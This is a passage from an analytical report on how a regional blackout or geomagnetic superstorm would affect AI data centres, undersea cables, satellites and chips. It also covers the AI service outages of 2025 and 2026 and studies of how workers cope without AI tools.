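The total is under two hours on top of the blackout. *Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments* (O'Neil, 2025) reports a warning from data-centre operators that a site-wide outage could destroy a model and force its developers to start again. That seems likely only if the developers save checkpoints rarely or lose the storage as well. With generators running, they can save a last checkpoint and send it elsewhere. Sending 7.7 terabytes over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes about ten minutes.

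Very large training runs need more elaborate protection, which could fail in a regional blackout. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure every 18 minutes. If each failure stops all the chips for 10 minutes, training makes progress only 44% of the time. Meta's solution divides the cluster into groups and restarts only the group that failed, which raises the figure to 80%. The groups are in different buildings, but the buildings are so close that they would probably all lose power at once.

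A live service loses less data than a training run, but its failure cuts off more users. Every answer in progress fails. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that a failed text-generation server can restart in under a minute, because it only has to reload the model. Restarting a whole site takes far longer, since cooling, networks and storage have to come back first. An agent hours into a task loses more if its progress hasn't been saved. When a server failed during one of Reflection's training runs, the affected agents had to start their tasks again.

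Users are cut off for as long as the site is down, unless other sites can take their requests. Suppose a company runs its service from five equal sites, each 90% busy. If one fails, the other four have spare capacity equal to 40% of a site, which is enough for less than half of the lost site's work. Pausing training elsewhere would free more chips, and the company could also switch users to a smaller model. According to American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), demand for AI computing exceeds supply, so spare capacity is likely to be scarce when a storm hits.

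### Refuelling when the region is dark

After the first day, the site depends on fuel deliveries. At 100 MW it burns 648,000 litres a day, which takes 20 road tankers, or one every 72 minutes.

Unloading the fuel can be a bottleneck too. Data Center Frontier's *Fuel Resiliency Demands More Than Just a Fuel Supplier*, a sponsored article, says that routine deliveries come in 4,000-gallon trucks that pump 60 to 100 gallons a minute. One truck pumping without a break would deliver 3,600 to 6,000 gallons an hour, but the site burns about 7,100, so it would need at least two trucks pumping at all times.

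Hospitals, water works and phone networks would compete with the data centre for diesel. A hospital that needs 2 MW (an assumed figure) burns about 13,000 litres a day, so the data centre would burn the same amount as 50 of these hospitals. The two data-centre clusters in northern Virginia have a combined maximum load of about 6,440 MW. Running both on diesel at that load would take about 42 million litres, or 1,300 tankers, a day. Fuel suppliers almost certainly could not deliver that much during a blackout, when depots may have no power for their pumps and traffic lights may be out.

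Shortages can begin very early. The Spanish blackout of April 2025 lasted less than a day in most places, yet Airbus's data centre in Madrid ran critically short of diesel because suppliers were overwhelmed, according to Uptime Institute's *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise* (2026). Bove's *This summer's heat is a live stress test for data centers* (2026) reports that floods in Texas in 2025 forced data centres onto diesel and cut off repair crews.

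Price alone would probably not send the fuel where people need it most. If a fifth of the site's power goes to cooling and other equipment, the remaining 80 MW can run about 570 racks of 140 kW, or about 41,000 chips at 72 per rack. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the site would earn about $2 million a day, while the diesel would cost about $0.9 million a day at an assumed $1.40 a litre. An operator who looked only at those figures would keep training models with diesel that a water works might need.

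Some governments classify data centres as critical infrastructure, which can help the sites secure fuel in an emergency. The United States has no such category for AI data centres, and the American Security Project wants the government to create one. But giving a whole site priority would put its training runs, as well as the services hospitals rely on, ahead of other users. Limiting the priority to the megawatts each site needs for essential services would avoid this.

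The best protection is fuel already on site. When diesel prices rose in 2026, Uptime Institute suggested that operators on stable grids could temporarily reduce their minimum stocks. That is reasonable advice for ordinary outages, but following it leaves less fuel for a severe storm, which can black out a normally stable grid.

### The grid operator's claim on the generators

Grid operators may want to use data centres' backup generators to relieve a strained grid. The US government estimates that the country has more than 35 GW of unused backup generation, according to the American Public Power Association.

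In January 2026, PJM received emergency authority to order data centres and other large customers onto their backup generators (Department of Energy, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026). Similar orders followed in May and during the July heatwaves. The order issued on 3 July allowed this only as a last resort, when PJM was already cutting off ordinary customers or would otherwise be about to (Department of Energy, *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources*, 2026). During the heatwave, PJM warned large customers to be ready to switch within 15 minutes, but never ordered them to do so (Hanson, *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*, 2026).

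An order like this could leave a site short of fuel if the grid then failed anyway. Six hours of running would use half the fuel in a 12-hour tank, but only 8% of the fuel in a 72-hour one. Following the order is still often worthwhile, because it may prevent the blackout and refuelling is much easier while the region has power. A site could agree with PJM in advance on a fuel level below which PJM would not call on it.

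The July order exempts generators that serve critical needs, including those at hospitals, emergency call centres and water works. It does not name data centres that run AI services for such places. Their operators might argue that these data centres count as "other similar facilities", but would want that settled before an emergency.

For a geomagnetic storm, the orders would also have to be in place beforehand, because firm warning comes less than an hour ahead. The government took one day to approve PJM's request in May and three days to approve its request in late June.

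### After the first week

Even with regular fuel deliveries, the generators become a problem. The engine maker Cummins says that under the international standard, a generator with a "standby" rating should run for no more than 200 hours a year, a little over eight days. Its average output over any 24 hours should also stay below 70% of its rating. At that limit, a steady 100 MW requires about 143 MW of generators, or 72 units instead of 50. The engines will keep running after 200 hours, but beyond the conditions their makers rated them for, and with spare parts and mechanics in short supply.

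If the site has cut its load, the operator can rest some generators and service them in turn. At 40 MW, 29 generators can carry the load within the 70% limit while the others are idle. Each generator would also take longer to reach its 200-hour limit.

If fuel deliveries stop, the operator should shut down before the tanks are empty. An orderly shutdown gives staff time to finish or move users' work, copy needed data to other sites and cool the equipment. It also saves fuel for essentials such as security, fire protection, monitoring and a later restart. If these need 1 MW, one tanker lasts about five days.

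If a site loses the transformers that feed it, the blackout may last a year or more, which no realistic stock of diesel can cover. The operator then has to move the service to another region, if there is capacity for it, or bring in another source of power.

### AI campuses with less diesel, or with their own gas

A blackout would shut down most of the computing at some AI campuses almost immediately. Microsoft built its Fairwater site in Atlanta without on-site generators or UPS systems for its main fleet of AI chips, relying on a part of the grid it considers very dependable. It says the site can achieve 99.99% availability, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year. A nine-hour blackout like Quebec's would equal about ten years of that allowance.

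Less backup makes sense for training, which can resume from a checkpoint. The operators in O'Neil's account agreed that reliability matters more once customers are using a model. But a site built for training, without backup, could later run services that people depend on. xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis for its own models and now sells computing power there to Anthropic, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026).

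Some training sites have no backup power, but Uptime Institute expects few builders to copy them. Computing equipment costs far more than backup power, so leaving it idle is expensive, and most owners want buildings that can handle many kinds of work. Uptime Institute earns money from certifying reliable sites, but its cost argument is sound for short outages. The argument is weaker for a storm that might come once in a century, which is why a site with excellent everyday reliability may still have only 12 hours of fuel.

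Other campuses generate their own electricity from gas, though this is still rare. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported about 2 GW in operation worldwide in March and about 114 GW planned. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, combines a grid connection with gas turbines. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* forecasts that the turbines will become backup once the full grid connection is ready.

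A campus that runs permanently apart from the grid would avoid both GIC and a regional voltage collapse, but it would have only its own generators to rely on. In July 2026, gas turbines at a small off-grid data centre in Virginia failed for 24 hours, and the site ran on diesel. At a planned Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, only 13 of 210 gas engines are for backup, enough to replace about 6% of the engines, according to Construction Owners' *Oracle and OpenAI to power new Texas data center off the grid*.

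A grid-connected campus with gas turbines may still be unable to use them in a blackout. A gas plant needs electricity to start, and once running it must set the voltage and frequency that the grid normally provides. A permanently off-grid plant has to be able to do both, but one that usually runs alongside the grid may need extra batteries, different controls and regular tests before it can start alone. AI training makes it harder to keep voltage and frequency steady, because its power demand swings quickly and there is no large grid to absorb the swings.

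The campus also needs gas to keep arriving. Wells, processing plants and some pipeline compressors run on electricity, and power cuts to them reduced the gas supply during the Texas blackout of February 2021. The government's July order exempted backup generators at gas pipeline and gathering facilities, presumably for this reason. Some turbines can burn diesel if the gas stops, but the campus would then need tanker deliveries, like other sites that run on diesel.

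## Undersea cables, satellites and computer chips in a storm

A data centre that keeps running through a blackout can still lose its connection to customers. If an AI company moves its users' requests to another continent, most of that traffic crosses the sea by cable, and researchers disagree about whether a superstorm would break the cables. Storms also disturb satellites, and the Sun occasionally sends out particles energetic enough to cause errors in chips on the ground. These all look like smaller threats to AI services than the loss of the grid, though no modern cable has been through a storm like the one in 1859.

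### The case that cables would fail

Optical fibre carries light, so GIC does not affect it. But the light fades with distance, and a long cable needs a repeater every 50 to 150 km to amplify the signal. Equipment at the two landing stations powers the repeaters through a copper conductor that runs the length of the cable and connects to the earth at each end. The conductor and the earth form the same kind of loop as a power line between two grounded transformers.

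In *Solar Superstorms*, the computer scientist Sangeetha Abdu Jyothi (2021) argued that a superstorm could cause internet outages lasting months. The repeaters in undersea cables run on about 1 A, while geomagnetically induced currents (GIC) can reach 100 to 130 A, and one failed repeater can disable a whole cable. Nobody knew how likely a repeater was to fail, so Jyothi applied a range of assumed probabilities to a map of 441 cables.

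| Assumed chance that each repeater fails | Undersea cables lost |
| --- | --- |
| 1% everywhere | 14.9% |
| 0.1% below 40° latitude, 1% from 40° to 60°, 10% above 60° | about 10% |
| 1% below 40°, 10% from 40° to 60°, 100% above 60° | 43% |

Cables between North America and Europe were the most vulnerable because they are long and run at high latitudes. In the milder of the two latitude-based scenarios, there was an 80% chance that every cable from the north-eastern United States and Canada to Europe would fail. Cables from Florida to Brazil survived, and several of Singapore's links survived even in the harsher scenario. Only 1.7% of long-distance land cables in the United States failed at the 1% repeater failure rate, since many are too short to need repeaters.

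These results depend heavily on the assumption that repeaters fail independently. A 9,000 km cable may have about 130 of them. If each independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all survive is 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27%. But repeaters in series carry the same current, so they would tend to survive or fail together. If all the repeaters on a cable always failed together, a 1% failure rate would disable about 1% of cables.

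The 100 A figure also looks too high for a cable. Jyothi gives the conductor's resistance as about 0.8 ohms per km, so driving 100 A through it would take 80 V/km, ten times NERC's benchmark field. Power lines can carry such currents because their resistance is far lower. Even 8 V/km would still drive 10 A through the cable, so much depends on the strength of the electric field at the seafloor.

### Google's reply

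Jyothi assumed that the current in a cable grows with the cable's length and that seawater, which conducts well, increases the current. Castellanos, Conroy and colleagues (2022), in *Solar storms and submarine internet cables*, dispute both assumptions. They work for Google, which owns undersea cables and could measure what happens on them.

A cable's power equipment keeps the current constant by adjusting the voltage, so changes in the logged voltage show how strongly a storm affects the cable. The Google team compared a month of voltage logs from two Atlantic and two Pacific cables with magnetic records from near the landing stations. During a storm with a K index of 7, the voltage on a 10,500 km cable from Los Angeles to Chile rose by only 10 V at each end.

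The rise was almost proportional to the magnetic disturbance and showed no clear link to the cable's length. The team attributes this to deep seawater, which shields the sea floor from fast magnetic changes, so most of the voltage arises near the coasts. Enright (2019), who worked for the cable maker SubCom, had also found no link with length in a September 2017 storm, in *How much Earth Potential Allowance is really needed for Submarine Systems*.

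To estimate the effect of a Carrington-scale storm, the Google team added a measurement from TAT-8, the first transatlantic fibre cable, whose voltage rose by about 300 V in March 1989. They extended the trend to a storm two to three times as strong and estimated a rise of just under 1,000 V. One of their Atlantic cables normally runs on 5,226 V from each end, and each end can supply up to 12,000 V, which leaves about 6,000 V to spare. They concluded that such a storm would not damage long cables and that the main risk to the internet was the loss of grid power.

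The measurements are much better evidence than assumed failure rates. But the strongest storm in the logs produced about 10 V, so the estimate extends the trend a hundredfold, with one older measurement in between. *Effects of geomagnetic field perturbations on the power supply of transoceanic fibre cables* (Mecozzi, 2022) also argues from theory that the voltage depends on the size of the magnetic change rather than its speed. The Google team filtered out the slower changes, so they may have missed part of the effect.

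### What newer measurements add

The largest voltage on record comes from TAT-1, an older transatlantic telephone cable. *Validating SCUBAS Predictions of Geomagnetically Induced Voltage in Submarine Cables* (Chakraborty, Hartinger and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a physics-based model against two historical storms. In February 1958, the voltage on TAT-1 swung by about 2,700 V, nearly four times the peak the paper gives for TAT-8 in 1989, although the 1958 storm was weaker on the Dst index (−426 against −589 nT). TAT-1 lay further north and partly in shallower water.

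Another estimate puts the peak voltage induced in the TAT-8 cable at up to 700 V, more than twice the value Google used. On that estimate, a storm two to three times as strong would induce 1,400 to 2,100 V.

Their model supports part of each side's case. Deep water weakens the electric field at the sea floor, as Google argued. But the voltage comes from the difference between the coasts and, to a significant degree, from the field along the route. Latitude and water depth therefore matter, and a finding from four cables may not hold for every route.

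As a rough stress test, suppose a superstorm induced three times the 1958 voltage, or about 8,100 V, in a modern cable along a similar route. If the two ends shared the load equally, each would take about 4,050 V, within the 6,000 V it has to spare. But if one end had already failed, the other would be supplying about 10,450 of its 12,000 V, leaving only 1,550 V to spare, less than the roughly 2,700 V swing of 1958.

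Enright considered the chance of a massive coronal mass ejection arriving while a cable was powered from only one end "vanishingly small", and suggested cutting the usual storm allowance from 0.1 to 0.01 V/km. This treats the two events as independent, but a storm strong enough to strain the cable could also black out the region around a landing station. The station's backup power would then have to last until the grid returned to keep powering the cable from that end.

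According to Castellanos and colleagues, if a storm exceeded the margin, the power equipment would shut down gently and staff would restart it afterward. An outage of hours or days on some northern cables therefore seems more plausible than months of repairs.

In *An investigation of geomagnetic effects on modern submarine cables*, Chakraborty, Boteler and colleagues compared their model with voltages recorded between Japan and Guam on the Australia–Japan Cable during the May 2024 storm. The model reproduced the timing and the slow changes but underestimated the peaks, so it could also underestimate the voltages in a larger storm. They leave the risk from a Carrington-type storm to future work.

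Operators publish few measurements. The Australian operator Vocus reports in *Space weather and the impact on submarine cable systems* that voltages on three of its cables generally stayed within tolerance over 12 months of low-to-moderate storms. After Google's reply, Jyothi still told The Washington Post that "we don't know how our infrastructure would respond" to an extreme event (*Is the 'internet apocalypse' nigh*, 2023).

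### Satellites

The extra drag during a storm can bring down satellites in very low orbits. In February 2022, a minor storm caught 49 Starlink internet satellites just after launch, only about 210 km up, and about 40 of them fell back and burned up.

Satellites at their normal height coped with the much stronger storm of May 2024. *The May 2024 geomagnetic storm* (Horne, Angling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of satellites changing their orbits rose from about 300 to almost 5,000 in a day. Most were Starlink satellites steering themselves by satellite navigation, without data on where other satellites were. Starlink had short, intermittent outages but lost no satellites. Horne and colleagues worry that in a larger storm one collision could produce debris that causes others.

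Radiation is a separate danger, as energetic particles can damage solar panels and electronics. The May 2024 storm was a weak test of this because few such particles arrived. Horne and colleagues describe an event in August 1972 as more than 600 times as intense, although their particle counts imply about 340 times. Many newer satellites use electronics not hardened against radiation, and nobody knows how many would survive a repeat of the 1972 event.

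AI services depend more on satellites for time than for carrying traffic. Receivers take the time from the same navigation signals that give their position, and in May 2024 position errors on the ground reached 60 m. A radio signal covers that distance in 0.2 microseconds, so the timing error was probably about that size, which hardly matters to a grid or data centre. Losing the signal altogether is a bigger problem, because receivers then have to rely on local clocks. A local clock's error grows roughly as

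time error = frequency error × time since the last signal

The table assumes a frequency error of one part in 10 billion for a good quartz clock and one in 100 billion for a rubidium clock. Real clocks also drift with age and temperature.

| Use | Tolerable error | Quartz clock lasts | Rubidium clock lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some mobile phone networks | 1.5 microseconds | 4 hours | 42 hours |
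| Comparing grid readings between substations | 26 microseconds | 3 days | 30 days |
| Ordering records in a database | about 1 millisecond | 116 days | 3 years |

Power stations can generate without satellite time, but operators use it to compare conditions across the grid at the same instant, which is especially useful in a storm. Data centres are less exposed to losing satellite time, because chips that train a model together synchronise by exchanging messages. A site still needs at least one good clock to correct the others, since an ordinary server clock can drift by a millisecond in under 20 minutes. Mobile networks are the most vulnerable of the three, and crews restoring power or repairing a data centre may depend on them.

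### Bit flips on the ground

A chip stores each bit as a small electric charge. When a very energetic particle from space hits the atmosphere, it produces a shower of other particles, including neutrons. If a neutron strikes an atom in a chip, the debris can release enough charge to turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. This bit flip does no lasting damage, but the chip may then use a wrong number.

Cosmic rays constantly cause bit flips in computer chips. Occasionally a solar eruption adds enough particles to raise radiation at the ground, an event called a ground-level enhancement. The Watchers (2025) reports about 70 recorded since the 1940s. The particles can arrive within minutes of the eruption, long before any CME, and they do not drive currents through the grid.

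The radiation enhancement on 11 November 2025 was the largest in almost 20 years. An October 2026 paper in the journal *Space Weather* describes measurements from the ground, aircraft and weather balloons at heights of up to 32 km. One flight from London to New York received 42.6% more radiation than usual (Lee, 2026, *Last Year's Monster Solar Storm Gave a Transatlantic Flight a 43% Radiation Boost*). Radiation levels varied greatly with place and height.

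Aircraft are far more exposed to radiation than data centres because there is less air above them. Twelve days before the event, a software malfunction caused an altitude problem on a commercial flight. Airbus blamed solar radiation and had about 6,000 A320-family jets taken out of service for a software fix. However, there was no solar storm on the day of the flight, and a single ordinary cosmic ray may have been enough to cause the malfunction.

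The worldwide network of ground-based neutron monitors recorded a radiation peak about 125% above normal, according to NMDB's *Coffee Lectures 2026* (2026). Over the whole event, the excess totaled about 600 percent-hours, equivalent to six extra hours of normal radiation.

The November event would have added very few bit flips in a large AI cluster. Suppose each chip has 800 megabits of on-chip memory, and each megabit suffers 10 flips per billion hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then have about 0.8 flips an hour, and the event would have added about five in total. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that clusters of that size already have about 80 failures a day. Error-correcting memory also repairs most single flips automatically.

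The strongest event on record, in February 1956, was a few dozen times as intense at its peak and, on the same assumptions, would add at most about 200 flips. The few that error correction missed could crash a job or, worse, silently corrupt a calculation. Developers can limit the harm by checking results and restarting from a checkpoint, as they do for other faults. Bit flips on the ground are therefore a minor concern compared with losing power.

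### Data centres in orbit

A data centre in orbit would lose most of this protection. The American startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. That month Google announced Project Suncatcher, which aims to link satellites carrying its AI chips, with two prototypes due by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. No company was yet running a sizeable AI service from orbit.

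When Google tested one of its chips in a proton beam, the memory began to behave irregularly at nearly three times the dose Google expected over five years in orbit. This is encouraging about gradual damage, but a solar radiation storm delivers its particles in hours or days, which is harder on error correction. Typical memory can repair one flipped bit in a block, but not two. If flips are random, the chance of two in the same block before a repair rises with the square of the radiation level, so a hundredfold increase in radiation would cause about 10,000 times as many unrepairable errors.

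Many of the proposed satellites would pass near the poles, where the Earth's magnetic field gives little protection from solar particles. Operators could shut the chips down during a radiation storm and restart from checkpoints afterward, which would suit training better than a live service.

Orbital data centres would run on sunlight, so a blackout on the ground would not cut their power. But one solar eruption can hit the satellites with energetic particles and, a day or so later, black out the grid with a CME. A company that kept its backup in orbit could lose both the backup and its data centres on the ground within the same few days.

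## What happened when AI services went down in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has reported a geomagnetic storm taking an AI service offline, but software faults, overload and failures at cloud companies often do. These outages show which services fail together and how people cope without them. Nearly all lasted only hours, and customers still had electricity and telephones.

### Six bad days, then 51

The most widely quoted count comes from Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that the company analysed 3.7 million problems reported by American users between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. It counted a "high-disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. The four main AI apps had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

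Anthropic's Claude passed the threshold on 39 of the quarter's 90 days, Google's Gemini on seven, Microsoft Copilot on three and ChatGPT on two. The total of 51 counts a day twice if two services passed the threshold on it.

Part of the rise probably reflects growth in users. Suppose a service has a median of 100 reports a day, so its threshold for a high-disruption day is 1,000. An outage that affects a fixed share of its users might produce 400 reports. If the number of users triples, an outage affecting the same share produces 1,200 and crosses the threshold. Claude was growing very fast, and its average of 2,830 reports a day in March 2026 was three times February's. A median over the whole period would lag far behind that growth.

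The method has the opposite effect on ChatGPT. ChatGPT had some of the largest spikes in the number of complaints, but it presumably gets many complaints on ordinary days too, which makes it hard for a spike to reach ten times the median. The count also doesn't reflect how long a failure lasted or what users were doing at the time.

AI services do appear to have become less dependable. The three apps other than Claude had 12 high-disruption days in early 2026, compared with at most six a year earlier. But the evidence does not support an eightfold increase in outages across the industry.

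### The AWS failure of October 2025

Some AI outages begin at a cloud company. A failure in the northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS) began on the night of 19 October 2025 and lasted more than 14 hours. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that the messaging app Signal stopped working and that Slack, Zoom and thousands of websites had problems. Americans filed more than 315,000 reports on Downdetector, according to IEEE ComSoc.

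AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the system that keeps the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. One program writes plans for which addresses to publish. Three independent copies of a second program apply them, so that the system survives the loss of one or two. The copies interfered with each other:

1. One copy ran unusually slowly while applying an old plan.
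2. Another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting outdated ones.
3. The slow copy overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked that its plan was current, but only at the start.
4. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and left DynamoDB with no addresses at all.

The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers repaired it by hand. They restored the addresses in 2 hours 37 minutes, less than a fifth of the outage's total length.

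Clearing the backlog took most of the remaining time. AWS must regularly renew its hold on each physical server before it can start new virtual machines there, and many holds had expired. When the database returned, the system tried to renew them all at once. Renewals timed out and went back into the queue, so the system made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually cut the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. The next system in line then had its own backlog. Quebec's local networks had a similar problem in 1989, when heaters that normally run at different times all came on together.

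Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout the October outage. A regional power loss that outlasted the backup supply would shut down every machine, and they would all have to restart through the same systems that jammed.

Using other regions gave customers only partial protection. Those who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still reach those copies. But for about an hour and a half, a defect that made Amazon's data-analysis service depend on a system in Virginia prevented some users in every region from running queries. AWS's support site switched to another region as designed but then blocked legitimate customers.

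Amazon Connect, which companies use to run call centres, failed as well. Callers heard busy tones or silence, and some human agents could not sign in. A company that planned to have people take over from its AI agent during an outage could have lost both if the people worked through the same cloud.

### When several chatbots fail together

Several AI services can fail at once because they share a supplier. In November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, which protects and delivers traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services worldwide (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*). Failures can also overlap by chance, or because users of one service move to another and overload it.

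On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok went down within about 80 minutes of one another. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that single outages are common but that losing all three at once is unusual. The times below are in Pacific time and come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

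| Service | Trouble began | Recovered | Company's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | about 6:30 | 10:05 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | about 7:43 | 8:17, with more errors until about 9:15 | A routing error, for the first period |

SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, apologised to its "impacted compute partners", which probably include Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in May to use all the capacity of that Memphis data centre, equivalent to about 276,000 Nvidia H100s. A fault in one city could therefore have disrupted both Claude and Grok, which compete for customers. Neither company has confirmed this, and SpaceXAI did not name the building that failed.

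ChatGPT has no such known link. AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime that morning, and Cloudflare said its services were working normally. Some people suggested that users locked out of Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT. The order of events is consistent with this, but OpenAI's routing error is enough to explain the outage, and OpenAI has not said whether extra traffic triggered the error.

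Coincidence is more plausible than it may seem, because Claude had so many bad days. Using Ookla's figures for early 2026, if Claude and ChatGPT had failed independently, the expected number of days on which both passed the threshold would have been

39 × 2 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.9

or nearly one a quarter. An overlap within the same few hours is rarer. On the other hand, demand rises sharply when American offices open, which may make faults more likely at the same time of day.

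The outage of 20 April 2026, reported as affecting several AI services, was probably a failure of ChatGPT alone. OpenAI (2026) reported that the disruption lasted from about 7:18 to 9:00 a.m. Pacific time, with the worst effects in South America, India and Europe. Moorhouse (2026), in *ChatGPT and Claude down for users in global outage*, cited Downdetector and reported that all the major AI programs were down. But eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates* describes only minor traffic spikes at Claude and Gemini, and says most rival services were stable. Claude drew thousands of Downdetector reports on an average day that spring, so some complaints about it on 20 April would be weak evidence of an outage. TechRadar's *Claude was down* (2026) places Claude's confirmed outage five days earlier.

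The spike on 20 April also shows that rival services could handle the users who switched to them during a 100-minute outage, though most users may have waited instead.

### What executives expect from a week without AI

None of these failures lasted a week, so the main evidence about longer outages is what executives expect. IBM (2026), working with the consultancy Oxford Economics, surveyed 1,000 senior executives in 16 countries between February and April 2026. Of these, 81% said that a seven-day outage at a vendor would cause severe or critical disruption, effectively halting operations.

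This forecast comes from people whose jobs involve AI, data or technology, and who may overrate the importance of what they manage. They reported an average of six AI-related disruptions in two years, but IBM's summary does not give their length or compare the forecasts with any measured loss. IBM also has a financial interest in the study's recommendation of "AI sovereignty", meaning control over one's own data, models and infrastructure, because it sells hybrid cloud systems and consulting for that purpose.

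The executives' answers about dependence seem more useful than the 81% figure. Only 9% said they fully understood their organisation's dependencies on AI vendors, models and infrastructure, so many of the forecasts must be rough guesses that could be wrong in either direction. And 71% said switching their main vendor or model would be difficult.

About 73% of the organisations said they deliberately used several vendors. The variety often has little to do with backup, since 69% cited independent decisions by business units as a reason for it. If the sales department uses one company's model and the legal department another's, an outage at either company stops one department, and neither department has a fallback unless it has tested the other's system with its own data and software.

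### What workers did without it

ChatGPT's suspension in Italy in 2023 was an early natural experiment. The country's data-protection authority acted against the service at the end of March, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries.

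*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) covered more than 8,000 GitHub users. Output in Italy fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the country banned ChatGPT, then recovered. Italians also increased their use of tools that get around internet blocks, so some of the recovery may have come from people regaining access.

The second study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 users and separated them by experience. After the ban, less experienced programmers temporarily produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. These results are hard to reconcile with a general collapse in output. The second study is better evidence because its sample is larger, though neither study could observe who had been using ChatGPT before the ban.

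Older evidence points to lasting benefits from using AI. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents. The agents had a tool, built on a model from the GPT-3 family, that suggested replies during chats. It raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15% on average. When the tool failed and gave no suggestions, agents still handled chats faster than they had before it arrived, and the gain was larger among those who had used it longer and followed its advice more closely. They seem to have learned from the suggestions.

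Both cases involved weaker AI than today's. The Italian programmers lost access to a chatbot that was four months old, and the support agents lost on-screen suggestions but kept doing the work themselves. Someone who now delegates a day's programming to an AI agent gets less practice at programming and would lose much more in an outage.

To study more recent habits, Oh and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea to give up chatbots for four consecutive working days. Six were students, and the others included a junior developer and a private English teacher. The participants kept diaries and then gave interviews of about an hour. The researchers did not measure output. They chose people who scored as dependent on AI, so the results describe heavy users rather than workers in general.

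The participants mostly coped by doing less or putting tasks off. They accepted rougher writing, spent longer searching the web, and in some cases worked overtime. Several avoided asking colleagues for fear of bothering them, though two who did ask found people more helpful than the chatbot. Some understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

All ten participants said that AI had got in the way of building skills. The junior developer described being "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Another participant had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and would not have joined if one had been due that week. The study may therefore have missed some of the hardest cases, because people could decline to take part when they most needed AI.

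Oh and colleagues argue that the difficulties reflect work routines built around instant help and are not evidence of lost ability, but four days of diaries can't really distinguish between these explanations.

### Detection rates in Polish colonoscopies

Testing directly whether people lose skill requires measuring how well they work without AI before and after they get used to it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports such a measurement. Four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Afterwards, the date of each examination determined whether the doctor used it. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

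| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenomas are growths that can become cancer, so missing more of them matters. The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

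The evidence for the fall is fairly convincing, but the evidence for its cause is weaker. The study was observational, so something besides AI may have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a specialist in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the clinics carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. This 74% increase in workload may have left the doctors more tired.

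The last row of the table adds to the doubt, because doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. The gap could be chance, but it is also what we would see if a heavier workload or different patients had lowered detection everywhere. The study covers only 19 doctors, and nobody tested whether their unaided rate would recover after a few weeks of practice.

The support agents kept some of their gains, while the doctors may have lost some of their skill. One possible reason is that workers can learn what a good answer looks like from suggested replies, whereas doctors who are shown a box around a growth don't get better at finding growths themselves. If so, the effect of an outage depends heavily on which skills people still practise while using the tool.

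### From hours to weeks

Much work can wait for an hour, so short outages seem to do little harm. Suppose a team completes 100 tasks a day with AI and 60 without it, and can complete 120 a day by working overtime once AI returns.

| Outage | Tasks postponed | Time to catch up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 hours of an 8-hour day | 15 | less than a working day |
| 4 working days | 160 | 8 working days |
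| 20 working days | 800 | 40 working days |

People adapt, which would shorten the longest case. If the team relearned enough to reach 80 tasks a day after the first ten days, it would postpone 600 tasks and need 30 days to catch up. But some tasks would have deadlines, and a missed payroll or medical appointment can't simply be made up the next month. The harm from a long outage could therefore grow faster than its length at first and more slowly later. None of the outages of 2025 and 2026 lasted long enough to show which effect is larger.

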